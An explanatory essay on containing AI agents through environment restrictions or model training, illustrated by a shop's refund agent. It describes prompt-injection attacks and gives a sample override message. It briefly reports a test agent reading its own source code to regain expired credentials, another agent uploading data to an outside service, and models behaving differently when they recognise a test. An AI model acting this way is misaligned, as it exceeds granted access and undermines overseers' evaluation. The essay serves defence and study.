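# Restricting Where an AI System Operates versus Improving the Model

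## Tested conditions, real conditions and the two ways to close the gap

Companies test an AI system under some conditions, and people then use it under others. Many of the system's failures come from this difference. One remedy is to restrict its use to the kinds of situation that the tests covered. Another is to train the model to behave well in situations that nobody tested. Most products combine the two, and people who work on AI safety disagree about which deserves more effort and trust.

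Suppose an online shop wants an AI system to handle refunds. The system reads a customer's message, looks up the order, examines any attached photos or documents, and decides whether to pay. If so, it sends an instruction to the shop's payment software. To test the system, the shop replays 3,000 past requests and compares its decisions with those made by staff. The system does well, and the shop switches it on.

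A system like this is an agent, meaning a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human input. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that a small error early in an agent's run can lead to a serious action later, because each step builds on the previous one and some steps change things in the outside world. A chatbot that misreads an order number gives a customer a wrong answer, but a refund agent that makes the same mistake can send money to the wrong person.

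### What the 3,000 requests left out

Most of the photos in the shop's old records are probably genuine, because faking a cracked vase used to take skill that it no longer requires. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026), fraudsters have used AI images of damaged goods to claim refunds on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac. The trade publication Digiday has reported AI-made shipping receipts for returns nobody sent, and AI-made police reports for parcels customers claimed never arrived. Xiao Jieyu (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, described a man in Hunan province who faked pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit, collected the refunds and resold the fruit. He did this more than 100 times before a court convicted him of fraud.

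The shop's own software changes too. A few weeks after launch, the payment provider might rename a field from "amount" to "refund_total" and add a few functions to the menu. Nothing about refunds has changed, but the agent knows the payment tool only through its written description. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studied such harmless changes by renaming fields, leaving outdated examples in the descriptions and adding irrelevant tools. On one benchmark, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 58%. Software that repaired faulty calls raised its score to 80.5%, with no retraining of the model.

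A customer might write, somewhere in a long complaint, that the assistant should disregard its earlier instructions and approve the claim in full. This is prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in content that a model reads to make it act against its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained why it works. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's complaint as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between them. Developers can train a model to favour the shop's instructions, which makes attacks less likely to work, but David C thought it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the vulnerability. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw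 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose a company's data without anyone clicking on anything.

These are all cases of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts these differences by which part of the task changes, and its scheme fits the refund agent. A forged receipt changes what the agent observes. A renamed field changes the actions open to it. If the payment software starts to time out at random, the same action leads to different results. If the shop starts counting the cost of losing angry customers, which the tests ignored, the same decision gets a different score.

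A test score may be a poor guide to how an agent performs in real conditions. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that an agent in use may meet cases much like the test cases, cases from another domain, or cases that users have worded to trip it up, and that the average score does not directly predict performance on any of them. It cites a comparison of agents across six benchmarks in which the correlation between the rankings on any two benchmarks ranged from 0.85 down to 0.32. At the low end, the ranking on one benchmark is a weak predictor of which agent will come top on another.

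Unlike a renamed field, forgery and injection come from people who respond to the agent. Once word gets round that the shop's new system accepts a photo of a broken vase, more people send photos of broken vases. Switching the agent on therefore changes the mix of requests it receives, and no set of past requests could have contained that change.

### Making the world match the evidence, or making the model cope with the world

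The shop could respond by changing the agent's deployment environment, meaning everything around the model in use, including who can use it, what data it reads, and which tools, accounts and networks it can reach. The shop sets the payment software to reject any refund above £50 and any second refund on the same order. Larger claims go to staff. It replaces the free-text message with a narrow interface, a channel that accepts only a few fixed kinds of input or output. Here the interface is a form that takes an order number, a reason from a short menu and an amount. The shop also writes an allowlist, a list of permitted actions with everything else refused. The agent may look up an order, issue a refund or pass the case to a person. The shop runs the agent in a sandbox with no web access. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process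 can reach.

With these limits in place, the shop can work out the most harm the agent could do with the access it has, which engineers call the blast radius. If 400 orders are open to refund, the agent can give away at most £20,000, however badly it behaves. The ban on second refunds matters as much as the cap on each payment, because without it the agent could refund the same order repeatedly and the total would have no limit.

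Such limits still leave gaps. The shop's cap would have let through every claim in the Hunan fraud, which came to a little over 16,000 yuan across more than 100 orders, or about 160 yuan (well under £50) an order. Xiao reports a proposal from Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, that might have caught them. Software would do the first check on small, ordinary claims, while frequent claimants, new accounts and large orders would go to a human reviewer. The form leaves customers nowhere to type instructions, but if it accepts photos, a customer could include written instructions in one.

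The other strategy, model improvement, leaves the agent's access alone and changes the model itself, mainly through training, so that it behaves better across conditions. The shop, or more likely the company that supplies the model, trains it on forged receipts, renamed tools and booby-trapped messages. The trainer hopes the model will learn general habits, such as checking a document against the delivery record or stopping to ask when a claim looks odd, that carry over to tricks nobody has invented yet. If this works, the shop gets a much more useful agent, one that can deal with a £400 sofa and a customer whose problem fits none of the reasons on the menu, but the shop also has to trust the model with that much money.

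### System prompts and safeguard classifiers

Many real safeguards are hard to classify as either restrictions or model improvements. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it reads before each conversation, and the shop could write "never refund more than £50" there. This instruction limits the agent only as long as the model obeys it, and a clever enough customer message may persuade the model not to.

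A safeguard classifier, a separate model that reads inputs, outputs or planned actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, is harder to categorize. Because it sits outside the agent, a shop might reasonably count it as part of the environment. But it is also a trained model, with its own training data and its own distribution shift, and a forged receipt that fools the agent may fool the classifier for the same reason.

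A limit on the deployment environment is a restriction if it is enforced outside the model and holds whatever the model tries to do. If a shop's payment software rejects every refund above £50, it does so even when the agent is confused, deceived or working against the shop. System prompts and safeguard classifiers are not restrictions in this sense, because both rely on a trained model making the right decision. The evidence for them is therefore a success rate on the cases that somebody tried, which is the same kind of evidence that supports model improvement.

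Hong, She and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They separate checks in ordinary program code, which they call symbolic guardrails, from training and from "neural" guardrails, in which one model watches another. One of their examples of a company rule is that refunds above $50 need approval. They observed that in a widely used customer-service benchmark, an airline agent can cancel a flight that has already flown, because the rule against it appears only in the prompt and the booking software doesn't enforce it. On the same benchmark, moving from GPT-4o to the later GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. Models newer than GPT-5 may well do better still, but a lower rate would not show that a violation is impossible, which is what a shop needs to know if it cannot accept a single bad payment.

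Hong and colleagues reviewed the rules for a customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 that applied, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The overall figure is a rough guide, because the proportion varied from 17 of 18 for the car to 34 of 57 for the medical records, and a language model had written the medical rules. The remaining rules concerned tone, not making things up, following steps in the right order, and judgement. Under one of them, the agent could offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asked for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking. A developer could enforce even that rule in code by blocking the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". The rule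 would then always hold, but the agent would turn away everyone who asked in other words.

David C recommends that designers put more weight on this sort of fixed safeguard than on keeping malicious text away from the model. David C also repeats a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the refund agent from paying anyone, since customers have no power to refund themselves. The shop would have to let the agent recommend a payment and have code release the money after checking the order, the delivery date and the amount.

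### Safety engineering and *Superintelligence*

The idea of approving a system only for stated conditions comes from safety engineering and is best known today from self-driving cars. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system's makers designed it to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from the car industry's standard on driving automation and lists limits of geography, time of day, environment, traffic and type of road. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, says a manufacturer has to show that the car drives safely inside the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, perhaps by handing control back to a human driver. Cameras may work poorly in low, bright sun, so the stated conditions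 should cover lighting. If the manufacturer cannot make a good enough case, it may have to narrow the conditions. The refund agent's equivalent might be claims of up to £50, made on the form, with everything else going to staff.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the concept to AI in general. She argued that auditors were trying to assess general-purpose models with no stated use, which made the job intractable because each possible use has its own risks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Khlaaf also objected to treating alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals match human values, as equivalent to safety. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt someone, so its risks must be assessed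 even when the intentions are good.

An operational design domain can include rules as well as physical limits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which applies the concept to agents built on language models, gives the example of a robot that is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but isn't allowed to at certain hours. If the robot operates outside its approved domain, every guarantee that depended on the domain lapses, whatever the robot is physically able to do. The paper acknowledges that conditions can drift after certification, and that the check on whether the system is still inside its domain may then become unreliable.

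*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares this tradition with the way AI companies assess their most advanced models. The paper uses "downstream" safety to mean judging a system in the context where it is used. A humanoid robot working among frail people in a care home needs a limit on how hard it can press. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near. "Upstream" safety assesses what a model is capable of, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before anyone has decided how the model will be used. Its main tools are testing, attacks by expert teams and further training, with some filters on the model's inputs.

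The two traditions judge failure rates by very different standards. Safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation or fewer, whereas McDermid and colleagues cite tests in which attempts to talk a model out of its rules succeeded tens of percent of the time. They decline to call that rate unacceptable, because it depends on the context of use. For example, a one-in-ten chance that the refund agent accepts a false claim is a nuisance if the shop can lose at most £50, but ruinous if the agent can empty the shop's account. They want the two kinds of work to connect, so that a general weakness found upstream becomes a specific question downstream. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, "distribution shift" becomes questions about whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning and are large enough to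 read from the same distance.

The other root is philosophical. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked how people might control an AI far more capable than themselves. He divided the answers into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* describes as influencing what the AI wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists methods of capability control, including boxing (reducing the AI's contact with the outside world), stunting (limiting its abilities or information), tripwires that shut it down if it crosses a set limit, and incentives to cooperate.

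Bostrom's division is close to the one between restriction and model improvement, but slightly different. The sandbox comes directly from boxing. Stunting can change the model itself by making it less able. Incentives work only if the AI concludes that cooperation is in its interest, so they fail the test that a restriction must hold whatever the AI tries to do. Engineers mostly ask which conditions will make a machine fail, whereas Bostrom was thinking about a machine that tries to escape its limits, and he regarded those limits as a stopgap. Even boxing, the simplest of them, is difficult because, as the guide notes at once, an AI has to interact with the world to be of any use. The shop can take away the refund agent's web access and free-text messages, but not its connection to the payment software.

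## What a test result proves about deployment

The refund agent has to be connected to the payment software, so the shop needs to know how often the agent will pay the wrong claim. The main evidence is the replay of 3,000 past requests. Even if the agent got every one right, it might still make mistakes in deployment, since an agent with a low failure rate can get through 3,000 requests by luck.

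If the agent fails on a share p of requests, and each request is an independent draw from the same mix, the chance of n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. A higher failure rate would make the clean run less likely, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule. If a side effect never appears in a trial of n patients, the company still has to allow that it could affect up to 3 in every n.

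The 0.1% applies only to requests like those in the replay.

### What restriction and model improvement each change

Let ε, the novel share, be the fraction of situations in use that the tests did not represent. Then:

failure rate in use = (1 − ε) × failure rate on tested situations + ε × failure rate on novel situations

Suppose 5% of the shop's real requests are novel. The shop has no data on how the agent handles these, so it has to allow for the agent getting all of them wrong. The upper bound on the agent's error rate in use is then 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 100%, or about 5.1%. The agent may do far better than this, but the shop cannot tell from the replay. Even three million clean replays of the same kind would lower the bound only to 5.0%.

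Restriction reduces ε. If the form, the allowlist and the transfer of odd claims to staff reduce novel requests to 0.1% of those reaching the agent, the bound falls to about 0.2%. The model itself hasn't improved, and the calculation still assumes that it fails on every novel request.

Model improvement leaves ε at 5% and lowers the two failure rates. To reach the same 0.2%, the agent's failure rate on novel requests has to be below about 2.1%. By the rule of three, the shop could show this with about 143 tests on novel requests and no failures, far fewer than the 3,000 tests it has already run. But suitable requests are hard to get, because they have to be a fair sample of the novel requests that customers will actually send, and any request the shop can write down in advance is, to that extent, not novel. The shop could let the agent make recommendations on live requests for a few months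 while staff make the payments, and pick out the cases that its old records don't resemble. That would work for the novel requests that turn up during those months.

The 0.1% figure for the restricted version is also an estimate and needs its own evidence. To support it, staff would have to review about 3,000 requests that had passed the new limits and find no novel ones. They would also have to agree on what counts as novel, which is hard when a good forgery looks like an ordinary photo of a broken vase.

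In both cases the shop combines two bounds, each with 95% confidence. Either could be wrong, so the combined result has only about 90% confidence. To get 95% overall, the shop could set each bound at 97.5%, which would raise the number of clean tests it needs on novel requests from 143 to about 220.

The formula gives the rate of mistakes, but the shop also cares how much each one costs. At a failure rate of 5.1%, a thousand requests could produce 51 wrong payments. If the agent can refund a £400 sofa, those payments could cost £20,400. With a £50 limit on each payment, they would cost at most £2,550, and with ε also cut to 0.1%, about £100. The £50 limit is useful because it caps each loss whatever the failure rate on novel requests. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper by Johnson and Butler, similarly recommends designing life-critical systems so that their reliability does not depend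 directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

A simpler environment also makes testing easier. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) contrasts cars for public roads with vehicles that do limited, well-understood jobs in protected places, such as a self-driving truck in an open mine. The truck may have to meet extreme safety requirements, but its makers have less variety to design for and assessors have less to check.

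### When a tested situation becomes more common

The formula treats each situation as either tested or novel, but many situations appear in the tests less often than they do in use. Suppose that 5% of the replayed requests came with photos, and that after launch 20% do, because customers have learned that photos work. If all the agent's mistakes involve photos, its overall failure rate will be four times what it was in testing.

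If no situation is more than w times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. For the shop, if no kind of request has become more than four times as common, w is 4 and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%.

Statisticians call the frequency of a situation in use, divided by its frequency in testing, the density ratio. Weighting each test result by its density ratio converts the failure rate in testing into the failure rate in use. If no density ratio is larger than w, the failure rate in use is at most w times the failure rate in testing. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that this method requires tests that could produce any situation that can occur in use. A novel situation could not have appeared in the tests, so its density ratio is infinite and the shop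 cannot use the bound for it. The shop has to handle the novel share separately, as described above.

A team that knows the ratios between how often inputs occur in real use and in testing can do better than the worst case by reweighting its test results to match real use. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) does this for language models. It takes a set of user queries with scored answers and an unscored set from the setting where the model will be used. It then estimates how much more likely each scored query would be in that setting and weights the scores to match. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) addresses the same problem for protection systems, which act only when something else goes wrong. It calculates what engineers can still claim about the probability of failure when the mix of test demands differs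 from the real mix.

In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the margin of error after reweighting grows in proportion to the largest ratio, so a shop with only a handful of photo claims in its records would need many more before the reweighted figure was useful. Trimming the largest weights makes the estimate more stable but biases it. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio is bounded or that the analyst knows it exactly, and a shop about to launch its first agent can't be sure of either.

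This also assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of requests changes but the right answer to each request stays the same. If the shop cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30, some answers that were right become wrong, and reweighting cannot fix that.

### Where the formulas break

Both formulas assume that requests are drawn at random, but fraudsters choose what they send. Suppose one photo in a thousand fools the agent. Honest customers will rarely send such a photo, but a fraudster who finds one can send it repeatedly, as the man in Hunan did with his rotten durians. The shop could not have calculated an upper limit on the density ratio for that photo beforehand. The novel share also rises with every new trick. A figure like "ε = 5%" is therefore reasonable for accidents but close to meaningless for attacks. The £50 limit and the ban on second refunds still apply in both cases.

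Trials are often not independent. If the shop's 3,000 requests consist of ten near-copies of each of 300 complaints, perhaps because of a bad batch of vases, the replay counts as closer to 300 trials, and the bound is nearer 1% than 0.1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and get a more cautious bound. Failures also cluster in use. When the payment provider renames a field, the agent may get every refund wrong until somebody notices.

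The bound applies only to the version the shop tested. Shops will naturally correct the agent's instructions after each mistake and rerun the replay until everything passes, but this fits the instructions to those 3,000 requests, so the last clean run proves much less than a clean first run would have. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also pointed out that fixing one fault in a program may introduce another, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. If the supplier updates the model every month, strictly speaking, the shop has to restart its count each time.

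Someone also has to decide which answers were right. The shop compared the agent's answers with its staff's, so if the staff had paid a forged claim, an agent that paid it too would have passed. Twenty years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests possible, and that the weak point had moved to the test equipment and whatever judges the results.

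A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as researchers have seen some models do. Its test results would then misrepresent how it behaves in deployment, even if the test requests were a perfect sample of those it receives there.

### How much testing rare failures need

A shop can run enough tests to bound its failure rate at 0.1%. Aircraft makers need far lower rates, and two papers in 1993 worked out what it would take to prove them by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Running a single copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would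 take an average of 114 years, and one failure is still too few for a reliable estimate.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer has no other grounds for trusting it, the chance that it will run for at least another t hours is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of a thousand more. An observer who already trusts the program can justify a bigger claim, but most of the confidence then comes from that earlier trust. To claim even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand, the observer must have more or less believed before the test that the program could run that long.

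Engineers hoped to get around this by combining several imperfect programs. Separate teams write three versions, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For very reliable systems, testing cannot confirm independence, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

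Suppose a shop puts a safeguard classifier behind its agent, and each misses one forged receipt in a thousand. Together they will probably miss more than the one in a million that multiplying their rates gives, because the best forgeries will probably fool both. Demonstrating a rate of one in a million directly would take about three million forged receipts with no miss.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with a good chance of detecting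 the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing that the cars are no worse on injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one, which the same cars could cover in two months. Test driving can therefore provide useful evidence about injuries long before it can provide any about deaths.

Critics have questioned the assumption of a hundred-car fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor calculated that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day for 250 days a year would take 14 years to cover 8.8 billion miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock give for measuring the death rate to within 20%. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in under six months. The objection is fair, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads amounts to releasing them, and any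 deaths they cause become part of the evidence. Waymo has built up its mileage largely by carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock expected something like this and recommended pilot schemes, with regulations designed to change as results came in. Another contributor to the thread thought Kalra and Paddock's question was too narrow, since nobody builds a car without many precautions, and preferred to ask how much the miles add to engineers' initial confidence.

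Littlewood and Strigini proposed designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need to be that reliable. They cited British guidance for nuclear power stations under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Separate safety mechanisms must provide any further reliability required. By the rule of three, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support such a figure, which is a lot of testing but feasible. In 2011 they stood by the argument but objected that people kept attributing to them a universal numerical limit they had never proposed. A protection system with a few lines of code can support a much stronger reliability claim than an air traffic control network can.

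### What agent researchers measure instead

Most benchmarks for agents report the share of tasks completed in a single run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation and nuclear engineering to measure four other things: whether an agent behaves consistently when a task is repeated, whether small changes disrupt its performance, whether its stated confidence predicts its errors, and how serious its violations are. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to state its confidence.

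An agent that succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)² for that task. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores only 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because a user can at least plan around its failure.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on customer service and barely on the general tasks. Agents that could do a task often did not do it consistently. Most agents coped well with broken tools and renamed fields, unlike the small Qwen model in the study of interface drift, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, but in every model the most common violation was getting a charge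 or refund wrong.

The rewordings and renamed fields are, in effect, novel situations created for testing, so they give the shop some idea of the failure rate it previously had to assume was 100%. But they cover only the kinds of novelty the researchers thought of, and the researchers left out attacks. The samples are also small. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. An agent that passed all 26 could still have a failure rate of up to about 11% on similar tasks, at 95% confidence. Running each task five times shows how consistent the agent is on those 26 tasks but doesn't increase the number of different tasks tested.

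Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks that generate new variations, repeat tests as conditions change, and set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it leaves a sandboxed pilot. They would set those minimums according to how much the agent does alone. An agent that gets 90% of refunds right and fails unpredictably on the rest could save time for an employee who checks each refund before paying it, but it would not be reliable enough to send the money itself.

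## The case for restricting the environment

The shop cannot prove in advance that its agent will never pay a false claim. People who favour restriction therefore ask how much harm the agent could do when it goes wrong. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe a year of running Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. They assume that "the agent will eventually do the wrong thing", either because an attacker misleads it or because it makes a mistake, so they put the limits in the software around the agent rather than in its prompt.

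Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, separates how likely an agent is to fail from how much damage a failure could do. Training has made failures rarer, but the possible damage keeps growing as companies give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which its engineers would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic advises developers to contain the agent through its environment first and to steer the model's behaviour second. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component. It supports making models more robust, but regards this as insufficient on its own.

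Restricting what a program can access is old advice in computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. It also advised designers to refuse access unless someone had explicitly granted it, which is how an allowlist works. Its glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. A language model is a lot like a borrowed program. A shop that uses one didn't write it and can't tell what it will do by reading it, but has to let it see customers' orders.

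### Who may use the agent

Making customers log in and letting them claim only on their own orders would be safer than letting anyone who finds the web page talk to the agent. The shop could then set tiers similar to those Wu Shenkuo proposed, so that only long-standing customers with few past refunds reach the agent. A login alone would not have stopped the man in Hunan, and tiers would have worked only if he kept using the same account.

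Azure SRE Agent has tiers of access because a whole team shares it. Some people can only watch it work. Others can chat with it but can't change its shared settings, and only administrators can approve the most powerful actions. The caller's tier determines which tools the agent has in that conversation, which memory it can read or change, and which credentials it can use. Mehta and Agarwal think the environment should be able to narrow the caller's authority, but the agent should never be able to widen it.

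Without that rule, a customer might persuade the refund agent to look up a stranger's order, which the agent has permission to see but the customer does not. Security engineers call a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it a confused deputy. If the agent keeps shared notes between conversations, a customer could also get it to write down that claims for vases need no photo, and the note would later apply to everyone.

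AI companies also restrict some entire models to approved users. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to release widely in April 2026, though it expects to make models of similar ability more widely available as defenders strengthen critical systems. Vetting doesn't stop an approved user from falling for a trick or losing a password.

### What the agent can reach

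During an early test at Microsoft, the agent lost access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, when its temporary login expired. The agent read its own source code, figured out the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete it, and saved the new credentials to disk. No attacker was involved. The agent could do this because it ran on the same machine as the software meant to control its access.

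Mehta and Agarwal describe how Microsoft then split the system in two. The software that directs the agent and enforces the rules stays in a trusted part. The code the agent writes and the tools it runs go into a small virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The team preferred this to a container, a lighter kind of sandbox, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. The agent can install and run anything inside the virtual machine.

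The tools inside the virtual machine still have to log in to other services, so Microsoft gives them placeholders instead of real credentials. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program outside the machine that checks each request and swaps the placeholder for a real credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, at one destination and for one operation.

In the shop's case, the agent might ask to refund £38 on order 4417. The proxy checks that the request is going to the payment provider, that it is a refund, and that the order belongs to the customer in this conversation. The proxy adds the shop's secret key only if all three checks pass. A fraudster who takes complete control of the agent still can't steal the key, because the agent never has it.

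Keeping credentials outside does not protect secrets that appear in ordinary data. Microsoft's agent once found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The team is now piloting a filter that removes secrets before the model reads them. The filter can only remove secrets it detects, so it protects less well than the proxy.

Microsoft also blocks outbound traffic by default, much as the shop's sandbox blocks the web. Another of Microsoft's test agents had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service it found online. That was a sensible way to do the job, but it would have leaked private data if the screenshot had come from a real customer. The refund agent might do the same with a blurry receipt that shows someone's name and address. If the sandbox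 blocks every destination except the order database and the payment provider, the upload fails and the agent has to ask staff for help.

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing the records that a check relies on. Suppose the payment code releases money only if the order record shows that the parcel arrived less than 30 days ago. An agent that can edit order records can change the date to pass the check, so the shop should let it only read them. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, offers an intermediate setting for folders, in which the agent can change files but not delete them.

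### What form the inputs and outputs take

The shop can replace free text with a form, but many agents have to read free text, so their designers need another way to keep that text from causing harm. Willison quotes a rule from a paper on design patterns for agents: once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the private data and send it out. Willison advises removing one of them, and external communication is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting the outbound requests ChatGPT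 can make. It doesn't stop malicious instructions from reaching the model. OpenAI's head of security said it was meant for people at higher risk, because it makes the product less useful.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to agents that can do harm without leaking anything. It lists three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent may have at most two of these within one session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it.

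The refund agent has all three, since it reads complaints, sees order records and pays out money. The shop can comply by using the form without photos, or by having a person approve each payment. Meta says the rule is about prompt injection and doesn't protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an order number.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL allows an agent to work with untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, it builds on Willison's own earlier design with two models. A privileged model plans the work and never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short computer program before anyone opens the customer's message. For a refund, the program might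 be:

1. Fetch the customer's message.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the order number and the reason for the claim.
3. Look up the order.
4. If the parcel arrived less than 30 days ago and the price was £50 or less, refund the card used for the order.
5. Otherwise, pass the case to staff.

Suppose the message tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and send £500 to another account. Only the quarantined model reads the message, and it can return only an order number and a reason. The plan has no step that sends £500 anywhere, and nothing in the message can add one.

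The message can still change the values the plan uses. In Willison's original design, an assistant emailing a document to Bob would look up Bob's address in meeting notes, and an attacker could edit the notes to substitute another address. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from, and the developer can write policies based on that source. The shop's policy might require the account receiving the money to come from the order record, never from the customer's message.

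CaMeL doesn't check whether the customer is telling the truth, so someone who falsely reports a broken vase in ordinary words gets the refund. An attacker may also be able to influence which of the planned steps the program takes, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. The paper applies CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports that some of the weakness remains even with extra defences.

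### The price of CaMeL in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how many harmless tasks teams of agents complete with and without CaMeL. In each team, a central agent hands out work to specialists. The tasks came from AssetOpsBench, which has 112 usable tasks about industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo, which has 97 office, banking and travel tasks.

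| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
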